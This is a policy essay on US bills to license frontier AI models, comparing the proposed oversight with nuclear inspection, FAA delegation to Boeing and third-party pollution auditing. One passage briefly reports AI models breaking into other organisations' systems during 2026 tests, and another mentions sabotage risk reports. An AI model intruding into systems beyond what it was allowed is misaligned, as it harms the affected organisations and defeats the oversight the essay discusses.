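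Congress can draft a bill quickly but is much slower to pass one. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Trahan took seven weeks to turn the core of a 269-page discussion draft into the first version of the FRONTIER Act, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor by mid-September.

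Kornbluh wants Congress to decide the main obligations once and leave the technical details to an expert agency with deadlines. If the agency missed a deadline, a default rule would take effect. She takes the idea from hazardous waste law. In 1984 Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency to set treatment standards for hundreds of wastes, and barred companies from putting a waste in landfill if it had no standard by May 1990. Companies that might otherwise have lobbied for delay needed the rules on time, and the agency signed the last set on the day of the deadline.

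An AI law could similarly forbid the release of models above a certain capability until the agency had published the tests they must pass. If releases went ahead whenever the agency was late, much as foreign arms sales go ahead unless Congress acts, developers would benefit from an overworked regulator. If every release had to wait, a president could stop the industry by leaving the agency understaffed. Kornbluh would also give the agency its own source of money, which reduces that risk.

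The SAFE AI Act addresses the same mismatch by slowing the companies down. Its regulator could make a developer set and keep to limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow, or on the resources it puts into developing them. The regulator could also require a specified amount of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

A regulator wouldn't have to review every version of a program from scratch. An official can approve an ordinary house without a hearing because the council has already written the rules. Similarly, a regulator could approve a minor update if it passed published tests. The regulator would still have to decide which updates were minor, and that kind of decision went badly wrong with one of Boeing's aircraft.

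### Seeing what the company chooses to show

Nobody can judge a model unless the company lets them examine it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, has reviewed Anthropic's reports on the risks from its models. For a review published in March, METR (2026) received an unredacted version of the company's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, including passages the public couldn't read.

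Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that the risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research and development was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which also drew on non-public material, found that the report didn't adequately support this conclusion. Anthropic deserves credit for showing a critic private evidence and letting it publish an unflattering verdict, but METR had that access at Anthropic's invitation. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece that favours licensing independent evaluators, says the strongest of them "survive on whatever access they can negotiate". In a September letter to Senate leaders, published by ARI (2026), a coalition of campaign groups likewise objects that voluntary transparency goes only as far as companies allow.

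The government's own testers are in a weak position. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) describes the testing centre as a tiny division that has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Kornbluh puts its budget at about $10 million a year, while the Food and Drug Administration spends $2.1 billion on overseeing drugs. The June draft behind FRONTIER would have authorised $100 million a year, fees from the largest developers and higher pay for technical experts, according to a summary by the Office of Rep. Trahan. Higher pay matters because the centre competes for staff with the companies it tests.

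### Inspectors who work at the plant

Nuclear power is the best American example of what the SAFE AI Act proposes. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission normally stations at least two inspectors at each power plant. The operator must give them an office and the same access as comparable employees, and plant staff must not warn one another that an inspector is coming. The commission forbids its inspectors to own shares in companies they oversee, and moves them after at most seven years so that they don't become too friendly with the staff.

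An inspector like this sees ordinary working days as well as the material a company prepares for a review. In an AI company, she could find out whether staff had ignored a warning or skipped a test to meet a launch date. SAFE's evaluators would also test models before a company used them internally. A licence that covered only public release wouldn't yet have applied when the models broke into other organisations' systems in the summer of 2026, because they did so during tests.

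However, a regulator that sees a problem may still not act. In late 2001 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's staff drafted an order to shut down the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio by the end of the year to look for cracks. The owner objected, and the commission let the plant run until February. Workers then found that leaking acid had eaten a hole about the size of a football in the lid of the reactor, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold in the pressure. The commission's inspector general concluded that the commission had allowed the delay in large part to spare the owner expense.

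A nuclear inspector can compare the pressure on a gauge with a known safe limit, but nobody has a comparable limit for most of what an AI model might do. The Washington Examiner piece argues that evaluators still can't say when they have tested a model enough to call it safe. Permanent access would help them notice trouble earlier, and their records might help researchers develop better tests, but an approval would still be less reliable than one for a reactor.

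The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that NetChoice, an industry trade group, objected that audits and data sharing under the June draft could put companies' trade secrets at risk. The risk calls for careful security, but nuclear and aircraft inspectors already see valuable designs, and federal law makes it a crime for officials to leak trade secrets.

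### What happened when Boeing checked its own work

The FAA has never had enough engineers to examine every part of every aircraft, so it authorises some of a manufacturer's employees to check the company's work on the agency's behalf. These employees usually know the design better than any official could. The arrangement had a good safety record for decades, but it failed with the 737 MAX.

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled. Boeing wanted it to fly so much like the older planes that airlines wouldn't have to train their pilots in a simulator, so it added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down if a sensor indicated the plane was pointing up too steeply. The FAA treated the whole aircraft as an amendment to a design it had first approved in 1967 and delegated much of the checking to Boeing.

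During development, Boeing made MCAS more powerful and extended it to low speeds, although it relied on a single sensor at a time. Boeing later admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived FAA officials about this change. Those officials, who decided what training pilots needed, agreed to leave MCAS out of their report, and airlines' manuals didn't explain it. Faulty sensor readings set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing a total of 346 people.

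The employees who did the FAA's checking still worked for Boeing. In a 2016 company survey, which a House committee quoted in its 2020 report on the MAX, 39% of respondents said they had felt undue pressure. Congress tightened the FAA's control over these employees in December 2020. But in January 2024 a panel blew off another MAX in flight, and the FAA sent more of its own inspectors into Boeing's factories. FAA head Mike Whitaker told senators that the agency had been "too focused on paperwork audits".

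A new version of an AI model can likewise look like a small update but contain an important change, which its developer will know about first. MONITOR and FRONTIER would partly avoid Boeing's arrangement, because the developer's own employees wouldn't do the checking. The July version of FRONTIER would impose fines of up to $1 million per violation per day and have the regulator license the checkers, according to a summary by the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026). But an outside organisation can be nearly as compromised as an employee if the developer chooses and pays it.

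*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, reports an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Auditors commonly reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. The researchers made these changes together, so the experiment doesn't show how much each one contributed.

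Pollution is easier to measure than the risk from an AI model, but the lesson about who hires the auditor should still apply. In SAFE, the government would assign the testers. Lawmakers who prefer private verifiers could get much of the same benefit by having the regulator choose them and paying them from a fund that all large developers pay into.

### What could go wrong with a licence?

Delay is the most obvious drawback, and nuclear power is a worrying precedent. Adam Hamilton, the senator-elect from Kansas, wants an AI regulator modelled on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which approved no construction of new reactors between 1978 and 2012. Much of that gap was due to weak demand for electricity and soaring building costs, which meant that hardly anyone applied for most of those years. But long reviews added to the costs, and officials get far more blame for approving a dangerous reactor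 than for delaying a safe one.

Licensing doesn't have to be that slow. Reviews of new drugs became much faster after 1992, when Congress let the Food and Drug Administration charge companies fees to hire more reviewers and the agency agreed to deadlines. An AI regulator could let developers fix security flaws immediately and report the fixes afterwards, because users would be less safe waiting for a fix. For the most powerful models, a review of a few weeks would still be much shorter than the wait that people accept for a permit to build an apartment block. Whether the review is worth the wait depends on how likely it is to find a danger that the company missed, and nobody has good evidence on that yet.

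Licences can protect big companies from small ones, which is why people were suspicious when OpenAI once openly called for them, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. If a review cost $20 million, a developer with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it, one with $500 million would spend 4%, and a start-up might have to close. Exempting small companies solves much of the problem, as long as those with dangerous models are still reviewed. The regulator could also charge fees in proportion to revenue. At 0.1%, the company with $500 million would pay $500,000.

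The industry may also capture the regulator, or write the law before a regulator exists. A company that asks for regulation doesn't necessarily want the rules the public would choose. In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the bill much weaker than FRONTIER and thought it might make dangerous releases legally harder to prevent.

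The White House can capture a regulator too. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that officials at the testing centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Kornbluh adds that the Supreme Court now lets presidents dismiss the heads of most independent agencies at will. All three bills place their regulator under the Commerce Secretary, whom the president can already dismiss at will. A secretary who could block any release would have a lawful way to threaten a company that criticised the president, which Hegseth lacked when he tried to punish Anthropic.

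For this reason, Kornbluh would write specific duties into the statute and let citizens and state attorneys general sue to enforce them. That would make it harder for a president to quietly drop the rules or apply them only to his critics. But federal courts generally require a citizen who sues to show that she has suffered or will soon suffer a concrete injury, which is difficult when the danger is a disaster that hasn't happened. The people with the time and money to sue may also be as unrepresentative as the people who speak at housing hearings.

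Finally, opponents say that a licence would hold back American companies while Chinese ones carried on. Congress could partly address this by requiring a licence for every company that sells AI services in the United States, including foreign ones. Aircraft are already regulated this way. Airbus needs the FAA's approval before American airlines can fly its planes, so Boeing doesn't lose customers at home by having to get approval too.

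An American licence would be much harder to enforce against files that anyone can download. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model as downloadable files, and American firms were soon running copies on their own computers. An American licence also can't stop China's army from using a Chinese model. The objection is therefore strongest against SAFE's limits on growth, which would directly slow American developers. Congress would have good reason to want similar commitments from China before using those limits for long.

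This objection is much weaker against resident inspectors, who needn't slow a company down unless they find a problem. They could even help it stay ahead by making it fix weaknesses that leave its work easier to steal. Kornbluh reports that Chinese laboratories have used tens of thousands of fake accounts to copy American models, and that a security firm's AI agents got into Anthropic's internal business systems in less than 12 hours.
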